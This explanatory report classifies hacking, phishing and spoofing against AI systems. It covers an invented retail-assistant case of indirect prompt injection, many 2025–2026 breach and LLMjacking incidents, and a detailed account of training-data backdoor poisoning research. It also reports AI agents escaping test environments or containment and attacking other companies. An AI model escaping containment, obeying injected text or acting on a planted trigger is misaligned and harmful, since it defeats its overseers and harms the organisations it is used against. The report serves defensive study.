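# Hacking, phishing and spoofing as threats to AI systems: how they differ and how security frameworks classify them

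## What do hacking, phishing and spoofing mean when the target is an AI system?

Hacking means getting into a system, or altering it, by defeating or bypassing its technical access controls. Phishing means using a deceptive message or page to get someone with legitimate access to hand over that access or misuse it. Spoofing means making a person, program or sensor accept a false identity, origin or signal as real. Attackers use all three against AI systems. They break into the computers that hold a model, trick the people who run it, and feed it forged messages, images and sounds. A defence against one kind of attack often does nothing against another.

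### What there is to attack

An AI system includes its model and the data, software, computers, connected tools and users around it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), by two researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, treats the AI as a single component connected to sensors, data stores and other software. It groups the possible points of attack into learned models, specialised data, software infrastructure, the run-time environment and hardware. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference vocabulary for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws a similar boundary and adds the private data a model can consult and the tools through which it can act.

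Some of these parts exist before anybody uses the system. The model learns from training data, which can be texts, images or records, and anyone who can plant something in that data may change what it learns. Training produces numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and editing them produces a different model from the one the developer tested.

Other parts matter once the system is running. The service is the software and hardware that receives questions and returns answers, usually over the internet, so outsiders have some access to it by design. Many assistants also fetch documents when a question arrives and add them to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This lets a shop change its returns policy and have the assistant quote the new one the same day, without retraining the model. Connected tools let the system take actions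 such as sending an email, querying a database or paying out money. An AI system that takes such actions as well as answering questions is called an agent.

An AI system also includes credentials and people. A credential is a password, key or token that proves who or what is making a request. Both staff and programs hold credentials. For example, an assistant that looks up an order uses its own key. Staff can change nearly everything described so far, while users can change very little, but users enter their own data and act on the answers.

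Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers on generative AI by what they control: the training data, the model, the queries, or the outside resources that the model reads. They deliberately leave out stolen passwords and tricked employees, because they treat attacks on the underlying platform as a matter for ordinary cybersecurity. That division is sensible for specialists, but it suits the system's owner less well, because a developer's stolen password can expose the same weights that an attacker might try to approximate through queries.

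Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University carried out the research for *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a report for the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The report classes a vulnerability as an AI vulnerability if it exists only because the system contains AI, and as a general software vulnerability if it would exist anyway. By this rule, planted training data is an AI vulnerability and an unpatched server is a general one. Smith and Ingram think general vulnerabilities deserve more attention than they get. They argue that cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematically crafted inputs, provided the attacker already has access to the machines, though they take this from earlier work and offer no count of their own. Getting that access is usually the hard part, and it is the purpose of much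 hacking and phishing.

### What an attack can damage

Security specialists describe the harm from an attack by the property it damages. Confidentiality means that only authorized people and programs can get information. Chatbots often run on hidden instructions that their developers regard as a trade secret, and Vassilev and colleagues report research in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60 percent of such instructions for certain combinations of model and dataset. Integrity means that data and systems stay correct and do what their owner intended. If a few marks on a stop sign lead a car's vision model to classify it as a speed limit sign, they violate integrity, even though nobody has touched the car's software. Availability means that authorized users get timely and reliable access to a system. An attacker can reduce it by hiding a short instruction in a web page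 that makes a chatbot reading the page do a long, pointless task before it answers.

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend to say "privacy" where other security people say "confidentiality", and they use the word both for leaks of personal data and for theft of the model's own details. Vassilev and colleagues also add a fourth aim for generative AI, which they call misuse enablement. The attacker gets round the owner's restrictions to obtain forbidden output, and may do so without making the system unavailable or causing it to leak anything.

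These properties describe the damage, while hacking, phishing and spoofing describe how the attacker caused it. Any of the three can harm any of the properties.

### How the glossaries define the words

NIST's public glossary gathers definitions from US government security documents. Its nearest entry to hacking is *hacker*, defined as an "unauthorized user who attempts to or gains access to an information system". Its closest term for the act is *intrusion*, a security event in which an intruder gains, or tries to gain, access to a system without authorisation.

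NIST's *phishing* entry has eight definitions. A typical one is tricking people into disclosing sensitive personal information by deceptive, computer-based means. All eight concern the theft of information, and those that mention a victim refer to a human being (an individual, a user or a subscriber). Both limits seem dated. A message that persuades an accountant to approve a payment steals no information at first, and software agents now hold access that is worth misusing. A working definition therefore has to cover tricking a target into misusing its access as well as giving it away.

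NIST's *spoofing* entry is broader. One definition is faking the sending address of a transmission to get into a secure system. Another is deliberately inducing "a user or resource" to take incorrect action, including through impersonation and mimicry. The definition includes resources, so the victim can be a machine. Two further definitions apply only to machines, describing false satellite-navigation signals that make a receiver miscalculate its position or the time.

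In everyday speech, "hacking" covers phishing and spoofing too. IEEE's overview *Computer hacking* includes phishing emails and deceptive phone calls. *hacker*, from the telecommunications standards body ATIS, gives five senses of the word, ranging from someone who breaks into networks to someone keen on computers. IADC's *Hacking*, written for the oil-drilling industry, reproduces an international cybersecurity guideline's definition of hacking as intentional access to a computer system without the permission of its user or owner. That definition covers both a thief who exploits a software flaw and one who logs in with a password he obtained through a friendly email.

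IRMI's *Hacking, Malware, and Social Engineering*, written for the insurance trade, also calls hacking a broad term, but limits it to access or harm achieved by thwarting "logical security mechanisms", meaning the barriers built into the software. It treats social engineering, the manipulation of people, as a separate threat. This narrower usage is more informative because the word "hacking" can indicate what needs fixing only if it has some such limit.

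### Which check failed?

The quickest way to tell hacking, phishing and spoofing apart is to ask which check failed. In hacking, the attacker defeated a technical control, for instance by using a software flaw to bypass a permission check. In phishing, the attacker persuaded an authorised person or agent, and the technical controls may all have worked as designed. In spoofing, a person, program or sensor accepted a false identity or signal.

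*Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. Spoofing is a failure of authentication in a loose sense that includes checks people don't think of as logins. For example, a clerk who glances at the name on an email is performing a weak form of authentication, and a door camera that compares a face with a stored photograph is also authenticating someone.

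The test helps identify what needs fixing. An IEEE overview of phishing contrasts technical exploits, which target software flaws, with phishing, which targets what IEEE calls cognitive flaws: urgency, authority and familiarity. Patching servers will not help an employee who believes her manager is waiting for a password.

The three categories overlap. Most phishing involves spoofing. Seven of NIST's eight definitions of phishing include a false identity, such as a bogus email, a fake website or a "counterfeit verifier" (a forged login service), and the glossary gives "verifier impersonation" as a synonym for phishing. The first example in Microsoft's *Spoofing* is an email from a seemingly legitimate account that captures the recipient's credentials, which almost anyone would call phishing. Phishing without spoofing is also possible. A contractor who writes under his own name and talks an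 employee into lending him a password has deceived her about his purpose, but not about who he is.

Spoofing does not require phishing. *Spoofing*, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, covers spacecraft whose onboard systems act on forged time tags, sensor readings or navigation signals, with no one on board to persuade. In facial identification, NIST's *Spoofing* refers both to an impostor who tries to pass as another person and to someone who tries not to match their own record. An AI system that depends on cameras or microphones faces the same problem, and its operators may never see a suspicious message.

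Phishing and spoofing can both lead to hacking. According to Verizon's *Credential theft prevention and protection* (2025), phishing is one of the main ways thieves harvest credentials, and a stolen credential lets them do anything the victim's account can do. Verizon says some thieves use it immediately, but just as often they wait until the first alarm has passed, so investigators may see the deception and the break-in as unrelated.

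### One attack, four steps

An invented example shows how these labels apply. A shop runs an AI support assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, consults a folder of help documents and issues refunds. The shop rents the AI model from a larger company, so its staff never handle the model's weights.

A developer at the shop receives an email that appears to come from the service where the company keeps its code. It warns that her access key expires today and links to a page where she can renew it. The page is fake, and when she pastes in her key, the attacker gets it. This step is phishing because the attacker tricked a person with legitimate access into handing over a credential. It also involved spoofing, since the attacker faked both the sender and the page.

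That night the attacker uses the key to enter the company's systems. The natural label is hacking, though it needs some defending because the access control worked as designed and accepted a valid key from the wrong person. VERIS, a scheme for recording security incidents, classifies the use of stolen credentials as hacking, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *VERIS action.hacking.variety.Use of stolen creds Mappings* show. ATIS's definition of *spoofing* includes the unauthorised use of genuine login data, however obtained, to pass as somebody else. Both labels fit this step, because the system accepted a false identity and the attacker thereby bypassed a technical access control. "Hacking" better describes what he gained, which is entry.

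The stolen key lets the attacker edit the help folder, so he adds a line to the refunds document that directs payments to his own account. This is still hacking, since he is altering a system without authority, and it damages integrity. It is also poisoning, which means planting data that change what a model learns or, as here, retrieves. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a single crafted document in such a folder was enough to steer a model's answers towards several malicious ends.

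The next day, a customer writes in about a broken kettle. The assistant finds the order, approves the refund, reads the altered document and sends the money to the attacker, using only the permissions the shop gave it. It failed to check where the text came from and treated the document as shop policy, although an outsider had written part of it. This last step can therefore safely be called spoofing. It is arguably phishing too, since a deceptive text led an agent with real authority to misuse that authority. Specialists use a separate term, indirect prompt injection, for text in the material a model reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions.

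The refund tool did not limit where the money could go. If the payment software had allowed refunds only to the card that paid for the order, it would have stopped the theft even after everything else had gone wrong. Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to assume that injected instructions will sometimes succeed, because existing defences do not stop every technique, and to restrict what a model can do with its access.

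| Category | Whom or what the attacker deceives | Part of the AI system reached | Typical first defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Possibly nobody; a technical control gives way | Running service, stored data, weights, help documents | Prompt software updates; accounts with only the rights they need |
| Phishing | A person or agent with legitimate access | Staff, users, credentials | Passkeys, which work only on the genuine site's address; confirmation through a second channel |
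| Spoofing | A person, program or sensor that takes an identity, origin or signal on trust | Incoming messages, retrieved documents, camera and microphone input | Checks on origin, such as sender authentication and signed files |

Each of these first defences has a gap. A passkey protects a login, but it would not have stopped the developer in the example from giving away a key that she could copy and paste. Signing the help documents would have exposed the forged line only if the attacker could not also use the stolen key to sign them. Short-lived keys with narrow permissions would have helped with both problems.

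### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

If the attacker had asked a chatbot to write the email to the developer, the theft would have involved AI twice, once as a writing aid and once as the victim. A reader could not tell from the phrase "AI attack" which was meant. The security company Sophos makes this the main division in *A double-edged bleeding edge* (2026), which separates malicious use of AI from malicious targeting of AI.

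They grade malicious use by how much the AI does. At the low end, a model drafts a phishing lure and a human sends it. Further along, malware queries a model while it runs. LameHug, which Ukraine's computer emergency team linked with moderate confidence to the Russian group APT28, got its Windows commands from a hosted language model. At the high end, the AI carries out most of the intrusion. Sophos' fullest example is a Chinese state-sponsored campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which the attackers aimed Anthropic's Claude Code at about thirty government and critical-infrastructure targets. The tool scanned internet-facing services, exploited a flaw in a public web server, collected keys and moved through the victim's cloud systems. In all these cases, the attackers used AI to hack or phish government bodies and other organisations, and were not targeting any AI systems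 those organisations had.

Malicious targeting covers poisoned models and data, the copying of a model through repeated queries, inputs that cause misclassification, and coding agents that install a compromised software package. When Sophos published, it had no evidence of criminals poisoning a language model's training or retrieval data in the wild. By that account, the altered help document in the shop is a realistic attack that researchers have demonstrated, but criminals are not known to have used it.

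Sophos argues for separating malicious use of AI from attacks on AI partly because they need different defences. Malicious use mainly brings more and faster attacks, many of which existing detection tools can catch, whereas attacks on AI raise questions of trust and supply chains that call for policy and secure design. The researchers also point out that a headline figure of a 300 percent rise in AI-related incidents means nothing if it lumps a phishing email written by a chatbot together with a coding agent that let a backdoor into a company's software.

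Attacks on AI systems are not always easy to separate from other attacks. Sophos lists "AI software impersonation" among attacks that target AI. In this attack, a person searches for a popular AI tool, clicks on a malicious advertisement and installs malware on their own computer. This is spoofing that uses an AI product's name as bait. A strict count of attacks on AI systems would exclude it unless the malware then steals credentials for an AI service.

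## How do intruders break into the systems that hold AI data and models?

Intruders mostly break into AI systems the same way they break into any other company's computers, through services wrongly exposed to the internet, flaws in suppliers' products, software packages containing malicious code, or poorly protected keys. Smith and Ingram argued this from earlier research, and the incidents of 2026 support their argument. The only route specific to machine learning is a model file that runs code when someone loads it. AI companies do differ from other companies in what an intruder can gain, which may be customers' records, training data, model weights, or the ability to run an expensive model on someone else's account.

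### Services open to the internet

Anyone who finds an internet service's address can send it requests, so its owner depends on the login check and on the code behind it having no exploitable flaw. In October 2026 WorkOS, a platform for software developers, found that an intruder had accessed one of its internal sales tools. The tool's API, the interface through which other programs request data, was reachable from the internet and accepted a predictable credential meant for developers' own test machines. Nothing limited how much one caller could download, and the company's monitoring did not flag the traffic, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). The first confirmed access was on 25 October, but WorkOS noticed only on 30 October, when the intruder fetched records in bulk. menow.fr's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données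 de WorkOS* lists business contacts, account histories and summaries of customer conversations among the records.

The intruder was an AI agent belonging to a security researcher who was evaluating ARTEX, software whose agents plan and carry out break-ins to test a company's defences. The researcher told WorkOS that the agent had escaped from an isolated test environment. An outside forensic firm matched the researcher's logs against WorkOS's, but nobody has published how the escape happened. The breached tool held sales records and no model, so under Sophos' division this was an attack with AI, not on AI. The same missing controls would expose a chatbot's customer records just as easily.

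In March 2026 a researcher at METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of advanced AI models, ran agents on a rented cloud server behind a Google login. A flaw silently disabled the login check and left the server open for several days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. An attacker found the server, prompted an agent there to reveal the key to METR's account with a model developer, and used the key for three weeks. The usage was worth about $600,000, although the developer had given METR the credits free. METR had trouble telling the attacker's usage from its own because its researchers also send models enormous numbers of requests.

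Engineers call the flaw in that login check "failing open". A check that fails closed locks everyone out when it breaks, so the owner notices. METR also discovered that a public page for viewing transcripts accepted database queries, and that a bug could have let those queries reach unpublished evaluation data. An independent researcher reported the bug. Attackers had also probed the page, apparently without finding the bug.

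Other attackers go after the software that companies install to use AI. Microsoft (2026) investigated three such break-ins. One hit LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to many models and stores the keys for all of them. Microsoft's investigators think the attackers combined two published flaws, one that let a logged-in user run commands on the server and another that weakened the login check. The attackers took the keys to the model providers, the connection details for the gateway's database and the keys that the gateway had issued to its own users.

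The attackers also targeted RAGFlow, which prepares documents for retrieval-augmented generation. They altered the program to send them each new provider key as an administrator entered it, so replacing the stolen keys would not have helped until someone found the altered program. At an installation of Kestra, which runs automated workflows, they probably used a flaw to bypass the login. They read secrets belonging to neighbouring programs and used the machine to mine cryptocurrency.

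Installing patches promptly closes flaws that the makers know about, and Microsoft also advises companies to keep the administrative pages of AI gateways off the internet. Neither measure would have prevented the break-in at Railway, a company that hosts other people's applications. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* reports that on 20 October 2026 an intruder used a previously unknown flaw in the system that builds customers' applications. There the intruder took a credential that Railway intended only for tasks such as storing finished builds. An internal workflow system also accepted it, which gave the intruder access to the records of 353 builds and a copy of Railway's source code. By studying the code, the intruder found a permission that Railway had set wrongly and used it to reach a machine that could decrypt customers' stored secrets.

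Each step after the first depended on one part of Railway trusting another too readily. Separate networks and narrow permissions limit what an intruder gains in cases like this one, where nobody could have patched the flaw. METR now runs its public applications in an environment separate from its internal systems, and WorkOS has cut its internally developed tools off from the internet.

### Software bought from other companies

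AI companies use much the same products as other companies for sales, hiring and office administration, and those products hold or can reach some of their data. Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, broke into Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, through such products. The Washington Post first reported the break-in in October 2026.

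Anthropic runs a bug-bounty programme that lets outside researchers look for flaws within set rules and earn money for reporting them. Cathedral's staff tried for several days to break in and failed. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* recounts that they then deployed AI agents, which found a way in through flaws in third-party business software in less than 12 hours.

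Cathedral and Anthropic describe the exposed data differently. Cathedral's draft report lists meeting transcripts, salaries and job offers, and internal Slack messages, some of them about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, human-resources and IT systems, containing business contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not confirm the categories on Cathedral's list. Anthropic also said that its source code, its model weights and users' conversations with Claude stayed out of reach, and nothing on Cathedral's reported list contradicts that.

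Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing the full extent of its activity, and called its "national security" framing exaggerated. Both had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells cyber operations to the US government and benefits from a dramatic result, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Neither has named the suppliers or published the flaws, so outsiders cannot determine how far the agents got. Anthropic says its monitoring caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and its staff shut off the access the same day. РБК-Украина's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов* adds that Anthropic switched off the affected products until their makers confirmed repairs.

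The supplier's flaw gave access to business records but, according to Anthropic, not to the systems that hold the weights. A company can maintain that separation even if its suppliers have poor security. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told TechRadar that a company is only as secure as its weakest supplier, which seems too strong for this case.

Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI* reports that researchers at the security firm Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July 2026. They found a flaw in Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's community forum, and used Claude to write code that exploited it. On the forum's server they obtained users' login tokens, which also worked on ChatGPT. Some belonged to OpenAI employees, and through one employee's ChatGPT account the researchers could read files in a private code repository called Monorepo. Two weeks before this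 break-in, a swarm of AI agents had escaped containment at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for others to download.

People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the reporters that Monorepo holds algorithms that make the company's models faster and more efficient, but they did not think it held weights. The researchers suggested a harmless edit to a documentation file as proof of access, and OpenAI did not accept it. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of the repository's metadata and code changes. Discourse fixed its flaw on the day the researchers reported it. OpenAI was also at fault, because a login for a discussion forum should not have opened a route to its source code. The company has since narrowed what those login tokens permit.

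Tokens also connect one company's product to another's. When an employee links a sales tool to the company's email or customer database, the tool receives a token that lets it fetch data without asking for a password again. In June 2026, attackers broke into Klue, a market-intelligence platform, using a credential left over from an abandoned prototype. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) describes how they changed Klue's code to collect its customers' tokens, then used the tokens to download customer records from services the customers had connected to Klue, such as Salesforce.

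Intruders can also get in through a supplier's AI tool. Vercel, a hosting platform, traced a breach in April 2026 to Context.ai, whose AI office tool one Vercel employee had used with a work account. The attacker used a token obtained from Context.ai to take over the employee's Google account and read some of the settings in which Vercel's customers stored credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026).

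Sometimes the supplier holds a copy of the data. In November 2025 an intruder at Mixpanel, an analytics company, took the names, email addresses and approximate locations of developers who use OpenAI's API. ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties* reports that OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned those affected to expect further attacks, since such details help a criminal write a convincing phishing message. A company can reduce all these losses by sending suppliers less data, giving their tokens narrower permissions and deleting unused connections.

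### Malicious code in trusted packages

Programmers build software from packages, ready-made code that they download from public libraries such as PyPI, the main library for Python. An attacker who gets code into a trusted package can run it on the computers of people who install the package, with those people's permissions, without breaking into each computer separately. Attackers did this to LiteLLM, the AI gateway, twice in 2026.

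The March attack began with Trivy, a tool that developers use to scan software for vulnerabilities. A group known as TeamPCP tampered with it, and LiteLLM's automated build system downloaded the altered copy without checking its digital identifier, according to 24 Канал's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026). This exposed a publishing token, and two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI. These versions searched each victim's machine for login keys, database and cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, and sent what they found to the attackers, according to OSV's advisory *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026). Installing one of the two versions was enough to trigger the theft, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*.

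PyPI quarantined the package within hours, but the attackers kept the stolen credentials. Analysts at CloudSEK and Hudson Rock estimated that these came from more than 2,500 organisations, and nearly five months later the security researcher Kevin Beaumont said that some still worked. Analysts at Trend Micro concluded that TeamPCP had not set out to attack AI infrastructure. LiteLLM happened to depend on Trivy, and compromising it was valuable because a gateway holds many keys in one place.

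In October, attackers broke into LiteLLM using a key that the project already knew had been exposed. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, which follows the project's own analysis, reports that on 27 May somebody published a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental LiteLLM service. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the service and found a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's entire code repository, which he used to obtain tokens for two engineers.

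LiteLLM had required approval from an account locked to a particular device before anyone could publish a release, but it relaxed that rule the week of the attack so that any two engineers could publish one together. The attacker then used two stolen tokens, one to start a release on 21 October and the other to approve it. PyPI quarantined the malicious version 101 minutes after its upload, by which time people had downloaded it roughly 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of the attack, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon credentials gave access to.

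Signed packages are the usual defence. A publisher adds a digital signature to each file, and the installing program uses it to check that the file came from that publisher and has not been altered since. A check on Trivy's identity could have stopped the March attack before it reached LiteLLM. In October, signing would probably have helped little, because the attacker went through LiteLLM's own release process, where the signature would have been genuine, and cancelling one key would have helped more. Users could also have protected themselves by waiting a day before installing a new version, although this also delays urgent security fixes.

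### Model files that run code when loaded

AI models are distributed as files containing their weights. For years, many developers saved models written in Python in a format called pickle, which can store almost any Python object. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and the program that loads the file follows those instructions. Whoever prepares the file can include instructions that have nothing to do with the model. Python's documentation warns programmers not to load pickle data they do not trust.

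Attackers can get in without defeating a login check by hiding commands in a model and posting it on a public site. When a researcher downloads the model and opens it, her computer runs those commands with her permissions. Computers that load models often have access to training data, other models and keys for cloud services, so a laboratory that tries out strangers' models on its main cluster takes a considerable risk.

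Safetensors, a safer file format developed by Hugging Face, stores only a model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so loading a file does not run code from it. However, some models come with separate programs that the user must run to make them work, and those programs can do anything the user can. The format also doesn't verify that the numbers are the ones the developer trained, which requires a signature. Files in older formats are best opened on an isolated machine that holds no keys and has no internet connection.

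### Stolen keys and LLMjacking

Most organisations that use large language models pay a provider for each request instead of running the models themselves. Their software sends an API key with each request to identify the account to charge. Anyone who copies the key can send requests charged to that account. Using stolen credentials to run AI models at somebody else's expense is called LLMjacking.

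Intruders can sometimes get in with a key that was left in public. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) describes a key that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left in public code. It gave access to at least 60 private models, some of which appeared to have been trained on internal data from SpaceX and Tesla. The security company GitGuardian alerted the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April. An outsider with the key could have queried the private models but could not have copied their weights.

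Hosting platforms hold many more keys. A programmer who builds an AI application on such a platform stores its passwords and API keys in settings called environment variables, which the application reads when it starts. The cloud-security company Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that disclosed security incidents in October and early November 2026, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Public accounts say the attackers shared an interest in environment variables, particularly AI keys. Wiz found no single flaw behind the incidents and not enough evidence to blame them all on one group.

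Northflank was among the breached platforms in Wiz's count. After an alert from Wiz on 30 October, it told customers to assume that all their environment variables had leaked, and it later confirmed that some had reported unauthorised use of their AI keys. Northflank also explained that replacing a key on its platform would not disable the stolen copy. Customers had to cancel the old key with the company that issued it, as menow.fr's *Des clés API d'IA utilisées sans autorisation* stresses. Trigger.dev, another platform in Wiz's count, disclosed its own breach within days. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported both breaches alongside one at WorkOS. As far as has been disclosed, WorkOS lost sales data and not AI keys, so its breach was not LLMjacking.

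Wiz traced what happened to two companies' keys after thieves took them from one of the platforms. Within 30 minutes, somebody sent a single request from a home internet address, testing the keys of several organisations at once. One company's key then received between 14 and 120 requests a day, which Wiz interprets as a check that it still worked. Heavy use began on the fourth day, with about 800,000 requests in 30 hours to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. The other company's key, which had restrictions on it, surfaced a week later, apparently in a pool of resold keys. One address used it to send about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours, and more than a million succeeded. The requests in the two cases would together have cost over $100,000 at list prices.

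That delay between theft and use makes short-lived keys attractive. A key that expired after a day would have stopped working before the heavy traffic began. But a thief who knew this would presumably act faster, and a day is long enough to do a lot of damage. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a thief who made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in charges. Key owners therefore need a spending limit as well as an expiry date, but not every provider offers a spending limit. For example, METR could not cap spending on its free credits.

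Stolen access is used quickly because there are buyers for it. Researchers at Google's threat-intelligence group and Mandiant, its incident-response company, found that one set of criminals breaks into companies and another runs services that pool and resell the stolen access. One such service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. The researchers think it can make a profit only with stolen keys. Some customers of these services may want more than cheap chat. Railway suspects that the keys stolen from its customers went to people who were collecting a commercial model's answers in bulk to train a copy, although it has not proved this.

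At Railway, the intruder searched the database for variables whose names matched AI providers, and the resulting usage cost an estimated $740,000. Who pays depends on the provider. When iTnews reported on the incident, Amazon and Google had begun refunds, but OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, was keeping to its no-refund policy. Railway promised to cover whatever the providers would not. LLMjacking can also cut off the owner's access, as in one of Google's cases, where the criminals used up the victim's quota serving their own customers.

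Organizations that don't use AI are still exposed. In several of Mandiant's cases, intruders switched on AI services that were off in the victim's cloud account. Defenders therefore watch for newly activated services and unfamiliar models as well as high bills. Small test requests are harder to spot, and one group kept them too small to trigger its victims' alerts.

A stolen AI key can also give an attacker access to data. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given an access key to Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others, and Fireworks exposed it. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that the attacker copied records of users' sessions with Cursor's coding agents. A few of these records contained passwords and keys, which gave the attacker access to some of Cursor's business tools. On 29 October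 the attacker used a stolen internal credential to put a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into Cursor's online marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users.

### Why weights are a special target

Companies can cancel a stolen key, as Northflank's customers did within days, but nobody can cancel stolen model weights. The thief can run the model on their own computers without paying for it, the developer cannot see what they do with it, and further training can remove the restrictions that the developer built in. The thief also gets the result of an extremely expensive training run in a single file transfer. Source code such as OpenAI's Monorepo would help a rival train its own model more cheaply, but the rival would still have to train it.

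*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 distinct ways to steal weights, including bribing or coercing staff and physical entry as well as hacking. It also describes five levels of security, from one that would stop amateurs to one that might hold against the most capable governments. Its recommendations to developers include keeping the weights on a small number of tightly controlled systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them.

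Developers cannot lock the weights away, because the servers that answer customers' questions need a copy. The size of the file makes the weights somewhat harder to steal. According to Mint's sources, a leading model contains trillions of numbers. At one byte each, a trillion numbers fill a terabyte, which would take more than a day to send over a connection limited to ten megabytes a second. An owner who limits and monitors outgoing traffic therefore has a fair chance of catching the theft while it is under way. The same limit would not stop the theft of an API key, which is a short line of text.

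None of the companies in these incidents has reported losing a closed frontier model's weights. Anthropic said that Cathedral did not reach its model weights, and the people who described OpenAI's repository did not think it held any. Fireworks found no evidence that its intruder had reached models, training data or customers' requests. These statements come from the victims. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer with poor records of who read its files might not notice a theft.

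## How can data and models be attacked without a break-in?

Attackers can target a model using only the access that everyone has. Developers train models on public web pages, which anyone can write, so an attacker can corrupt, or poison, a model by putting harmful content on those pages. Developers also sell answers to anyone who opens an account, and an attacker can use an account to copy a model's abilities or extract personal data from it. Vassilev and colleagues group these attacks with evasion, in which the attacker alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it.

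### Poisoning the training data

An attacker who poisons training data often wants to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so the developer's tests will probably miss the backdoor. The attacker can do this without access to the developer's computers, by publishing text that the developer will later collect.

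A trigger works because of how language models learn. During training, a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. If a few hundred documents each contain some ordinary text, then an odd phrase, then random tokens, no token is a better guess than any other after the phrase. The adjustments therefore push the model towards treating all tokens as about equally likely after that phrase. When somebody later types it, the model picks tokens almost at random and produces gibberish. Clean documents hardly ever contain the phrase, so they probably do little to undo the association.

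In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many planted documents it takes to poison a model. Most of them worked at Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute or the UK government's AI Security Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount.

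The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset to teach the model to produce gibberish when it saw a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of a real document, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. Anthropic explains that an attacker might put the trigger on particular websites, making a backdoored model useless when it retrieves a page from one of them.

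To test the backdoor, the researchers gave each model 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its output. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores high. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the text had visibly broken down. The attack did not work reliably on any model with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at all four sizes, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The backdoor also took hold after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, however much clean text the models had processed in between.

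Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as the 0.1 percent used in one experiment that Souly and colleagues cite. The poisoned documents in their study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035 percent of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. An attacker who needed 0.1 percent would have to plant about 7,100 such documents to poison the smaller model and about 155,000 to poison the larger one. If 250 are enough for both, larger models are no better protected, and a developer who collects more of the web gives the attacker more places to plant them.

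The same pattern appeared with other behaviours. The researchers taught a half-trained model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success still depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when their share of the data varied from 0.1 to 5 percent. They also tested fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a model into an assistant. The trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Companies often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, so an attacker might be able to poison it by working for one, although nobody has studied closely how practical that is.

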